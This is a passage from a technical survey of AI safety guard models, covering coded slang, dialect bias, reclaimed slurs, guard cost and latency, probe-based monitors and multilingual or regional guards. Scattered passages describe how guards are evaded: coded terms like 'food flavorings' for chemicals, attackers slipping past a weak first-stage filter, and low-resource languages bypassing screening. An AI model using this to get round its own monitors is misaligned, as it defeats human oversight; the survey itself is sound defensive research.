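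The list helped all three models find more coded phrases. GPT-5.4 gained the most, but a larger share of what it marked was wrong. Two of four older classifications made GPT-5.4 do worse than it did with no list. Simple classifiers trained on the labelled posts judged only about 68% correctly when the test posts came from different keywords than the training posts, because they had learned particular words.

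When the coded wording was also in another language, the models did much worse. On 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4 without the list judged 58% correctly and found only 12% of the coded phrases. The list raised these figures to 70% and 36%.

Detecting that a message is coded doesn't establish whether it is harmful. People write "unalive" in threats, but also when they talk about grief or ask for help with suicidal thoughts on a platform that hides posts about suicide. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore suggest using a detector of coded language for early screening and having a separate model or person judge the intent. In a two-stage system, the small guard could pass coded messages to the larger model. But the tests used large general models, so it isn't known whether a small guard would detect the coding.

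### Youth slang

In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions that people born since 2010 use on gaming, video and social media platforms. They asked 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3) what the expressions meant, how context changed their meaning and whether they could be harmful. They found significant gaps in the models' understanding.

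Players say "let him cook" when someone is building well in a game, meaning that others should leave him alone because he is doing something impressive. They also say it to mock a weak player who has just boasted that he can win. A model that has learned both meanings may still need the earlier messages to choose between them. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025), a study of language that young people find toxic, similarly found that GPT-4o and GLM-4 did better when they received background information about a message.

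These were general models rather than guards, but *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested guards and moderation tools on young people's conversations with chatbots. F1 ranged from 9 for OpenAI's moderation service to 73 for NVIDIA's Aegis, and a guard the team had trained on similar conversations scored 88. The low scores are weak evidence of trouble with slang, because the test covers 78 kinds of risk, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and many of them are absent from the older guards' rules. The guards could have understood every word and still let the conversation through, as with the elderly users in *GrandGuard*.

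An operator with many young users would need a test that combines those users' slang with requests that the policy model would answer. Mehta and Giunchiglia's list of expressions, which includes young people's own explanations, would be a good start, but it dates from 2025 and is already becoming outdated.

### Dialect and reclaimed words flagged as abuse

Guards also flag harmless speech because it resembles abuse, a problem whose history Sabadin and colleagues review. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Some of the bias came from the labels in the training data, since annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect. The same year, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in all of them. In 2021, Dias Oliva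 and colleagues reported that a widely used scoring service rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade insults as a form of affection, and the service apparently scored these insults as hostile.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, cause the same trouble. In the 2021 HateCheck test, four classifiers correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Swearing for emphasis is common in ordinary text, so training data contains far more harmless examples of it than of reclaimed slurs.

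Current guards still flag reclaimed slurs. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of them. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and four general models on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, against Black people, gay men or women, and community members had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly all of the derogatory ones, so it barely distinguished the two.

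Systems built for moderation were not consistently better than general models. Llama Guard 3 and the general Llama 3 had almost the same F1, while ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2. All eight systems agreed poorly with the community's labels, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was highest for the slur against women and lowest for the one against Black people.

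Some of that disagreement probably comes from how the posts were labelled. The posts and labels are from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), whose collection is unrelated to de Kock's despite the name. Annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, but the guards received only the text, without that assumption. The annotators also disagreed with each other. On a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement, they scored 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay men and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The systems' results were also best for the first and worst for the last, so noisy labels may explain part of the especially poor result for Black users' speech.

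WildGuard flagged almost everything, so its result doesn't depend much on the labels. However, it is designed to screen requests to a chatbot, and the posts weren't requests. Both recent tests also concern particular words, so they don't show whether today's guards still penalise the grammar of African American English, as the classifiers of 2019 did.

### Why a word list raises both recall and false alarms

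The obvious fix for a guard that misses coded terms is to also flag any message that contains a term from a list, which adds flags but never removes any. Each new term raises recall by the share of harmful messages that contain it and were not already flagged, and it raises the false-positive rate by the share of harmless messages that meet the same two conditions.

Suppose a guard screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the operator adds "snow" to the list of flagged words. If the word appears in 10 harmful requests that the guard had missed, recall rises by 10 percentage points. If it also appears in 1% of the harmless requests, the false-positive rate rises by only one percentage point, but the guard flags 999 more harmless requests, on topics such as skiing or the weather. Only about 1 in 101 of the new flags is correct. An invented word such as "looksmaxx" produces fewer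 accidental matches, but most people who use it are asking about haircuts and exercise.

Sabadin and colleagues measured the effect with a public list of offensive English words. With very common words such as "people" removed, the list missed 60.7% of the hateful statements and flagged 52.7% of the harmless ones. With those words restored, it missed 45.7% and flagged 70.2%. Recall rose by 15 points but the false-positive rate rose by 17.5, so the longer list was slightly worse at telling hateful statements from harmless ones. The test was especially hard for a word list because the hateful statements contained no slurs. The list caught them largely through words like "gay" and "black", which also made it flag harmless statements.

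Explaining the exception to the guard has a similar weakness. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, the average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 45 to 64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a general drop in scores rather than better reading of the posts. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the sentence may also have helped the guard distinguish the two a little, but it made the guard more likely to pass real abuse. For Llama 3, adding definitions of both uses made the results worse.

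The information a guard lacks is often outside the message. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". This is harmless if an older brother is planning a surprise present, but may be grooming if an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old. To distinguish these cases, a guard needs information about who is writing to whom and what they said before. With slurs, it matters who the target is and whether the writer belongs to the group the slur refers to. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found that annotators' decisions to report a post depended on whether the slur was derogatory and whether the writer had aimed it at themselves.

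A chatbot's guard rarely has information about who the user is, and asking people to state their race or sexuality to avoid a false alarm would be a bad solution. The guard often doesn't need this information. A user who pastes in a friend's message and asks what a word means wants an explanation, whoever wrote the message, while one who asks for twenty insults to send to a classmate wants abuse, even if every word is mild. The guard can usually distinguish these requests by the task and the earlier conversation, if the operator lets it read both. A guard on the output can also check whether the policy model wrote anything abusive, which is evidence that a social media moderator doesn't have.

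## What a larger guard costs

Larger guards usually handle rarer languages better, so an operator could narrow the knowledge gap by using one. But a guard screens every message, and nearly all are harmless, so a larger guard raises the cost of screening all traffic for the sake of the few harmful messages.

### Compute that could serve users

Computation per token is roughly proportional to active parameters. A guard with 8 billion parameters that reads everything once therefore needs about 8% as much computation as a policy model with 104 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a guard with 0.6 billion needs about 0.6%. These figures are rough because reading a token usually takes less computation than writing one, and some guards read the same text more than once.

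Real systems have used more compute than that. Anthropic reported that its first-generation Constitutional Classifiers, which are guards trained on examples generated from a written list of rules, raised compute costs by 23.7%. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that reasoning about safety policies had used up to 16% of total compute in some launches, which adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else.

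*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models any filter that runs much faster than the model must miss some harmful prompts. The theorem concerns worst cases, not ordinary slang or translation, so it is little help in estimating how large a guard must be to read Swahili.

### Delay before and during an answer

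Users notice a guard mainly as a wait before the first word. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of guard calls. Its guard meets the target on inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, not counting network delays. It does so partly by outputting its verdict as a single token and storing the processed form of its fixed instructions. It also uses a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parameters but uses only a few billion of them for each token. This design suits a guard that needs wide knowledge because the extra parameters can store more without slowing it much, though they all take up memory.

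A guard can also run at the same time as the policy model. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes a test in which Llama Guard ran on a second graphics processor (GPU) while the policy model wrote a 200-token answer. The verdict was ready before the answer was finished, so the guard added no delay, but it occupied the second GPU. When the two models shared a server with room for 16 requests, the server could handle only eight guarded requests at a time.

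Running the guard in parallel hides its delay completely only if the system holds the answer back until it is finished. If users see the answer as the model writes it, the guard has to keep checking. In *ADTGuard* (2026), checking after every token raised the wait for the first token from 104 to 127 ms and the time for a 1,024-token answer from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds, or 12%.

An agent's guard may have to check every action. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check and made about four checks per task, which came to 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the task time. Agent users would probably mind this delay less than chatbot users would.

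### Delay by size

A guard's size affects its speed less than one might expect. Zaratiana and colleagues timed four guards on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

| Guard | Parameters | Delay, 64-token message | Delay, 1,024-token message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 26 ms | 73 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 426 ms | 486 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 85 ms | 314 ms |

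ShieldGemma, the largest guard, was faster than both versions of Qwen3Guard because it outputs only "yes" or "no", while Qwen3Guard outputs a short verdict with several labels. GLiGuard doesn't generate any text. A language model processes a whole message at once but generates its output one token at a time, so a few extra words of output can add more time than billions of extra parameters. ShieldGemma's lead shrinks on longer messages because processing the message takes up more of the total time.

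Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared more guards, this time in batches of eight messages.

| Guard | Parameters | Tokens written | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 12 | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 12 | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 12 | 64 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 3 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 3 | 62 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 1B | 279 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 8B | 285 | 792 ms |
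| RealGuard | 8B | 15 | 57 ms |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard seems far faster in the second table than in the first, probably because each time in the second table is that of a whole batch divided by eight. Zaratiana and colleagues report 14 messages a second for batches of eight, or 71 ms each, which is close to the 64 ms in the second table. The second table is therefore a better guide to computing time per message than to how long a user waits.

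The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard is about 13 times the size of the 0.6-billion version but took only twice as long per message. That is a modest slowdown for a gain of 12 points of F1 in rarer languages on RTP-LX. The slowdown would probably be greater on a busy server, where larger batches would use much of the GPU capacity that a small model leaves idle when batches are small.

Writing out reasoning takes much more compute. GuardReasoner writes a justification of about 270 tokens before its verdict, yet its 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 84.0 over three tasks, slightly below the 84.5 of Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Liu and colleagues retrained GuardReasoner to reason in its activations instead of in words. The resulting model, RealGuard, was 14 times as fast at the largest size and scored 84.9.

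The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes a case for "safe" and a case for "unsafe", then weighs them. On one GPU it judged 1.5 messages a second, compared with 15 for a guard that doesn't reason. At those rates, an operator receiving 150 messages a second would need about 100 GPUs instead of 10. The paper also cites earlier work in which unrestricted reasoning added 171% to a guard's delay, while reasoning limited to one sentence added only 35%.

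### Guards that run without a GPU

Some guards are simple enough to run on an ordinary processor. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues trained several to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The one that needs the least computation, a support vector machine, adds up learned weights for the words and word pairs in a message. Another, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. The other three guards in the table are neural networks that ran on a GPU.

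The researchers ran three tests, and the table shows results from two. For the first test, they mixed nine collections of prompts, so the guards had trained on prompts similar to those in the test. For the second, they trained the guards on four collections and tested them on the other five.

| Guard | Delay | Cost per million messages | F1, familiar collections | Recall, unfamiliar collections |
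|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | 96.4 | 27% |
| LightGBM | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | 96.8 | 26% |
| Mamba (0.13B) | 24.3 ms | $6.80 | 96.0 | 98% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | 96.3 | 48% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | 97.4 | 67% |

The dollar figures are rough estimates. Majhi and colleagues timed the guards on a 32-core server and an A100 but used rental prices for smaller machines, which understates the costs. They also assumed a machine handles one message at a time, which overstates the costs, especially for GPUs.

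The guard costing 17 cents did almost as well as the one costing $13.54 on familiar prompts, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks on unfamiliar ones. A classifier of this kind gives no weight to words that were absent from its training data, such as new slang. The cheap guards had an advantage only in the third test, where the researchers disguised familiar prompts with swapped letters, digits and invisible characters. LightGBM's F1 in that test was 94.8 and Gemma's was 68.7.

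Mamba's 98% is less impressive than it looks because Mamba also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test, and its training data may have included altered prompts from the collections that were supposed to be new to it.

### Cost and recall in a two-stage system

In a two-stage system, where a cheap guard escalates suspicious messages to a costlier one, the average cost per message is:

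cost = first-stage cost + share escalated × second-stage cost

In a hypothetical example, the first stage costs 1 unit per message and escalates 5.5% of messages to a larger guard that costs 25 units per message. The average cost is 1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 2.4 units per message, which is less than a tenth of the cost of using the larger guard on every message.

If only the second stage can block a message, the system's recall is:

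recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on what was escalated

First-stage recall here means the share of harmful messages that the first stage escalates. The next table continues the invented example.

| Messages | First stage escalates | Second stage catches | System catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| A dialect | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| The dialect, with a perfect second stage | 30% | 100% | 30% |

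If the first stage escalates only 30% of the harmful messages in a dialect, the system can't catch more than 30% of them, however capable the second stage is. Replacing the second-stage guard with one that uses twice as much compute would raise average compute from 2.4 to 3.75 units and add at most 3 points of recall in the dialect. Escalating 60% of the harmful messages instead of 30% would double recall.

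If the system can identify a message's language, it can send every message in a language the first stage handles badly straight to the second stage. If that language made up 2% of traffic, the average cost would rise from about 2.4 to 2.9 units. This routing wouldn't help with slang or a dialect that the system can't distinguish from standard speech.

Majhi and colleagues tested a pipeline with a weak first stage. LightGBM blocked messages it scored above 0.65, passed those below 0.35 and sent the rest to Mamba. On the unfamiliar collections, LightGBM and a set of fixed text patterns caught about 28% of attacks. Adding Mamba raised this to about 40%, but Mamba caught 98% when it read every message.

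The paper reports that LightGBM confidently passed 72% of the attacks, 2,307 in all, so they never reached Mamba. This can't be quite right, because the paper also credits Mamba with recovering 397 of them. At most 60% of the attacks never reached Mamba, which is still a majority. Widening the range of scores that LightGBM escalated from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 on the unfamiliar collections from 47.8 to 57.3. On familiar prompts, the wider range hardly changed F1 and added only about a millisecond.

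The pipeline escalated 20.3% of the unfamiliar prompts, so the formula gives a cost of $2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80, or about $4.15 per million messages. The paper gives $3.58, apparently because it leaves out the first stage's cost for escalated messages. Either way, the saving over running Mamba alone ($6.80) was small for such a large loss of recall.

### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, reduced costs far more. In the team's first two-stage version, both guards were language models. If the larger guard costs 1 unit per message, the first guard costs 0.33 units and screens every message, while the larger one screens only 10% of them. The average cost per message is then 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The best way to save money was therefore to make the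 first stage cheaper.

In the final version, a probe on the activations of the policy model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores each exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a guard trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute, so the average compute per exchange falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure.

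The table compares four of Anthropic's systems. Compute is relative to the previous generation, and the third column shows how many serious weaknesses testers found and in how many attempts.

| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
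| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single guard that reads both sides, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Compared with the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Some of it came from a newer base model and engineering changes, which by themselves cut the Haiku guard's compute to a third. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4's traffic.

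A guard that read the request and answer together used 50% more compute than separate guards, but it helped with coded language. Attackers had persuaded the policy model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which a guard that saw only the answer could easily miss. The request often reveals what the code means, so a guard that reads both doesn't need to know the code in advance.

The team measured the flag rate by running the final system on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. To test robustness, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that, on more than five of the questions, got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack worked on all eight. Testers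 found only one or two weaknesses in some of the systems, so the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports no results by language, so its low flag rate could hide a serious problem for some users. If a language made up 1% of the traffic, the system could flag 5% of the messages in that language and still have an overall rate of 0.05%. The flag rate also doesn't measure how many harmful messages the system missed. The tests covered weapons, where much of the danger lies in technical detail, so they are weak evidence about slang or local taboos.

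### What size of guard a cheap monitor is worth

Before building this system, Anthropic researchers compared monitors that use little compute with separate guards of several sizes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained each monitor on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They tested the monitors on disguised dangerous questions, prompts from human attackers and harmless text, and scored them mainly on how many harmful prompts they caught at low false-positive rates.

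One kind of monitor was a probe, and another reused nearly all of the policy model's computation, retraining only a copy of its final layer to label the prompt as harmful or not. The table gives each monitor's compute as a share of the policy model's, and the compute used by the separate guard that performed about as well.

| Monitor | Cost | Comparable separate guard |
|---|---|---|
| Probe averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than one at 0.6% |
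| Probe with a moving average over tokens | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | About 25% |

The study's summary places a good probe at the lower end of its range, where it matches a guard 2% of the policy model's size. For a policy model with 100 billion parameters, the probe would match a 2-billion-parameter guard, and the retrained layer would match a 25-billion-parameter one. Some of the compute figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' details confidential, but both methods clearly use much less compute than the guards they match. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement.

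Averaging over the whole prompt worked badly because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. The probe instead computes a moving average of the score across tokens and uses its highest value.

The researchers also used each monitor as a first stage, followed by a guard as large as the policy model. The moving-average probe and the retrained layer each cut compute by more than a factor of ten with little loss of performance. Some of these two-stage systems did slightly better than the large guard alone, probably because the first stage removed harmless prompts that the large guard would have wrongly flagged.

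Kramár and colleagues found much the same for requests to help with cyberattacks. Their best probe made about as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a guard, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A system that consulted Flash only when the probe was unsure did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

The evidence for these savings is stronger for ordinary traffic than for determined attackers. The people who wrote the attack prompts in the 2025 comparison were attacking different guards, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can fool the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. Someone writing in a language that the first stage handles badly could get past it without trying. The training prompts included several languages, but the comparison gives each monitor one score for the whole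 test, so a probe that matches a 2-billion-parameter guard overall could be much better or worse than that guard in Yoruba.

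## Ways to supply the missing knowledge

A probe takes the policy model's activations as input, so in principle it can use whatever that model has learned about Yoruba. This works only if a harmful request produces similar activations in Yoruba and in the languages the probe was trained on. One remedy is to find the part of the policy model where that similarity is strongest. The other remedies are to give the guard a translation, regional training or extra facts, have it classify something other than the request, or pass the message to a reader who understands it.

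### Borrowing the policy model's understanding

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, gave each layer of a language model a universality score:

score = average similarity of a sentence and its translation − average similarity of a sentence and the translation of a different one

The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. If translations average 0.8 in some layer and mismatched pairs average 0.5, the layer scores 0.3. A high score means the layer responds more to a sentence's meaning than to its language.

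The researchers computed the scores for Llama 3.3 70B, using sentences in 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, which encode English by a fixed rule such as shifting every letter. Layer 57 of 81 scored highest for the natural languages. Ciphers scored much lower, so the model probably represents the meaning of enciphered text poorly.

OmniGuard is a small neural network that reads the activations from layer 57, averaged over all the tokens in the message. Verma and colleagues trained it on 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, and on translations of them into 28 other languages and 8 ciphers. The table shows the percentage of test prompts that OmniGuard and three separate guards classified correctly.

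| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| Aegis Defensive (7B) | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |

OmniGuard loses less than 3 points in low-resource languages, while PolyGuard loses 15. But many of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard can score well on them just by flagging more. Aegis probably did so well on ciphers because it flags text it can't read. On the four test sets that also contain harmless messages, PolyGuard averaged slightly higher than OmniGuard (75.3% to 73.4%). The choice of layer mattered, since a version of OmniGuard that read the last layer averaged only 59% on those sets.

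OmniGuard stays weak in languages where Llama itself is weak. Verma and colleagues had Llama judge whether film reviews in each language were positive or negative, and OmniGuard generally did better in the languages where Llama did better at this.

The probe takes almost no extra time once the policy model has processed the message. It scored a set of 520 prompts in 0.04 seconds, while Llama Guard 3 took 87 seconds. The operator needs access to the policy model's activations, which rules out most models hosted by another company, and has to train a new probe for each policy model. But if a new policy model has learned another language, the probe can benefit from that, while a separate guard cannot.

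A probe can also adapt quickly. When Verma and colleagues disguised harmful requests as computer code, OmniGuard's accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples. This suggests that a probe might also learn new slang from a few examples, although code is much easier to recognise than an ordinary word with a second meaning.

A guard that uses the policy model's understanding also inherits its blind spots. In Karne's test, for example, both the policy model and the probes relied on blunt wording as a sign of harm. Khatri and colleagues warn that such detectors may also inherit the model's biases and flag some styles of language too often.

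The objection is weaker when the problem is a missing language. If the policy model can't read Igala, the probe will miss harmful requests in Igala, but the model can't help much with them either. The dangerous requests are those the model understands but doesn't mark as harmful in its activations. It is unclear how common these are in low-resource languages, because Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues got conflicting results. OmniGuard's results don't settle this, because they cover all harmful prompts instead of only those the model would answer.

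### Translating first

An operator can also keep an English guard and have a separate model translate messages for it. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built such a system for 132 languages. A version of the translation model mBART-50 produces the English text, and a guard with 3 billion parameters judges it. To train the system, they assembled 5 million examples, using several language models as a jury so that no single model's biases would decide the labels.

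*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested X-Guard on SEA-SafeguardBench and found that it did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English. On prompts that were about local topics and had plain intent, its AUPRC (where 100 is perfect) was 97.0 in English and 86.1 in the local languages. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which reads those languages directly, scored 98.4 and 97.3. The guards differ in other ways, but they scored almost the same in English, so X-Guard's translation step is the most likely cause of most of its drop.

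Translation looks better when the alternative is a weak classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, compared the two approaches on toxic posts and comments. In 13 of 16 languages, translating into English first beat the best classifier that had not trained on similar posts. Against classifiers trained on posts from the same collection, translation won in only 3 of 7 languages. The study chose the best combination of translator and classifier for each language after seeing the results, which probably favoured translation because it had more combinations to choose from. With one multilingual classifier held fixed, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

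The classifiers in that study were small encoders, so the study doesn't show that translation would help a current multilingual guard. Translation also helped most in languages with plenty of text on the web, where translators are better but a guard is least likely to need help.

A general language model used as a translator may also refuse to translate harmful text. After Meta's researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B further on translation, it no longer refused in the samples that people checked, but detection got worse in some low-resource languages. An operator could instead treat a refusal as a flag, since it suggests that the text is harmful.

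Translation can delay the guard considerably, because the translator has to write out the whole message before the guard can start. For a long message, that means a thousand tokens or more, while the guard's verdict may be three tokens.

### What translation loses

*Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses the term "deleted toxicity" for a translation with fewer toxic items than the original, and "added toxicity" for one with more. Deleted toxicity makes a guard miss harm, and added toxicity causes false alarms. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), errors are especially likely in dialect and in text that mixes languages. *Omnilingual MT* also presents OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages, which could make translation unnecessary.

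Translation often renders slang literally. Puns are even harder to translate because they depend on sound. Chinese internet users write "river crab" to mean censorship because the Chinese term sounds almost like the word for "harmony", an official euphemism for censorship. A literal English translation loses that meaning.

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a similar problem in Taiwan, where people write a vulgar Hokkien word for sex using Chinese characters chosen for their sound. Llama Guard 3 let through a prompt containing the word. A translator that reads the characters as standard Mandarin would probably lose the meaning too.

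Translation usually preserves local references, but that doesn't help much if the guard lacks the facts behind them. For example, a faithful translation of a request that mentions sky lanterns wouldn't add that they endanger aircraft.

### Training a guard for one region

Fine-tuning can supply words, facts and local judgements together. The four regional guards below got their data in very different ways.

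| Guard | Parameters | Examples | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | 8B | 386,661 in nine languages | English safety data, adapted to each culture and translated |
| IndicGuard | 4B | About 25,000 for training in each of 11 languages | Mostly translations of CultureGuard's data |
| SEA-Guard | 4B, 8B and 12B | About 870,000 in each of eight languages | Written by language models about local topics |
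| TWGuard | 8B | 16,267 for training, from Taiwan | Chatbot requests and forum posts |

TWGuard is the clearest case of a guard that needed regional knowledge more than another language. The Chinese word *xífù*, for example, usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere. Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom took prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and post titles from PTT, a large Taiwanese forum, and had people label the more suspicious ones. To get more examples of harmful prompts, they had an uncensored language model rewrite harmless prompts as harmful ones, and annotators kept the rewrites that qualified as harmful.

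The team then trained Llama Guard 3 on this data. On 665 test prompts, its recall rose from 56% to 94%, and its false alarms on 532 harmless prompts fell from 14 to 1. About 69% of the harmful prompts that the original guard missed phrased a remark as a casual question, a habit on local forums. One example was the question of how many more years it would take gay people to die out now that they could marry.

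A much smaller dataset of 1,078 training examples, about half of them harmful, did nearly as well, with 98% recall and a 1.7% false-positive rate. This suggests that the guard could already read most of the text and mainly had to learn a few local conventions.

The test overstates TWGuard's performance because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training data. General toxicity filters had also given the harmless prompts low scores before the test, so few of them look alarming, and the false-positive rate of 0.2% will probably be higher in real use. TWGuard could also be relying on writing style to spot harmful prompts, since 621 of the 669 that people found came from the forum. But its F1 also rose from 54 to 65 on ToxicChat, a separate collection of mostly English chatbot requests, so it evidently learned more than the style of one forum.

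SEA-Guard relies on synthetic data instead. A 27-billion-parameter model trained for Southeast Asia wrote requests on 53 kinds of topic, such as food and festivals, each as a person of a given age, sex and country. Tasawong and colleagues removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label confidently, so the guard couldn't rely on a few telltale words. Native speakers reviewed a sample and found that about 8% of it, mostly in Burmese, was poor in both writing and labels.

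The next table shows AUPRC on the cultural part of SEA-SafeguardBench, where the harm often lies in breaking a local taboo.

| Guard | Requests, English | Requests, local languages | Answers, English | Answers, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 55.4 | 44.1 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 54.2 | 47.6 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 58.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
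| SEA-Guard (4B) | 58.3 | 61.2 | 73.7 | 69.4 |
| SEA-Guard (12B) | 59.7 | 61.7 | 75.4 | 73.2 |

On requests, the smallest SEA-Guard roughly matches a general guard almost seven times its size. The largest version beats Qwen3Guard by 14 points in the local languages but by only 5.5 in English. Purely cultural knowledge should have produced similar gains in both, so much of the improvement probably comes from better handling of the local languages. Several of the SEA-Guard researchers also built the benchmark, and they used its three labels in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to apply this benchmark's labels, not only from learning facts about the region.

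The team found that adding general safety data made the guard worse on cultural content. An operator may therefore have to choose between a guard specialized for one region and one that does fairly well at everything, or run both.

### Does adapted English data teach culture?

In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to get cultural data without local writers. A language model picked out the English examples tied to a particular culture. A second model replaced their names, foods, festivals and other references with ones from the target culture, and Google Translate translated the result. The researchers then translated each text back into English and dropped it if an English guard gave the two versions different labels.

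An earlier English-trained guard with the same base model averaged an F1 of 64.2 on eight multilingual tests. Training on plain translations raised this to 81.7, and cultural adaptation, which introduced new festivals and foods, added only 1.1 points. The final version, which added translated jailbreaks and stricter filtering, scored 84.2. Most of the gain therefore came from training on safety examples in more languages. Adaptation kept the original categories of harm, so it couldn't teach the guard about harms missing from the English data.

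The gains carried over to languages outside the training data. In an experiment covering 17 languages, training on four languages instead of two raised F1 on requests by 5 points on the team's own test and by 8 on PolyGuard's. Training on twelve instead of four added a point or less. Transfer has limits, though. In Abdullahi and colleagues' African-language test, CultureGuard did not clearly beat a guard that flags everything.

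In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) took most of their data from CultureGuard's dataset and translated it into ten Indian languages. IndicGuard's F1 on requests was 88, compared with 82 for CultureGuard, but the test items came from the same source as IndicGuard's training data. In six related languages that it had not been trained on, such as Nepali and Konkani, its F1 averaged about 80. Adding the culturally adapted examples to the general ones barely changed F1, which went from 82.0 to 82.1 on requests and from 78.5 to 78.4 on answers.

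The paper also reports no false alarms on XSTest, but its percentages add up only if the team counted just one of the 450 prompts as safe. The standard XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The guard flagged 263 prompts, so if the team used the standard set, at least 63 of the flagged prompts were safe, a false-positive rate of at least 25%. IndicGuard's own test set also would not have revealed the weakness in romanised Bangla that Kabir and colleagues found.

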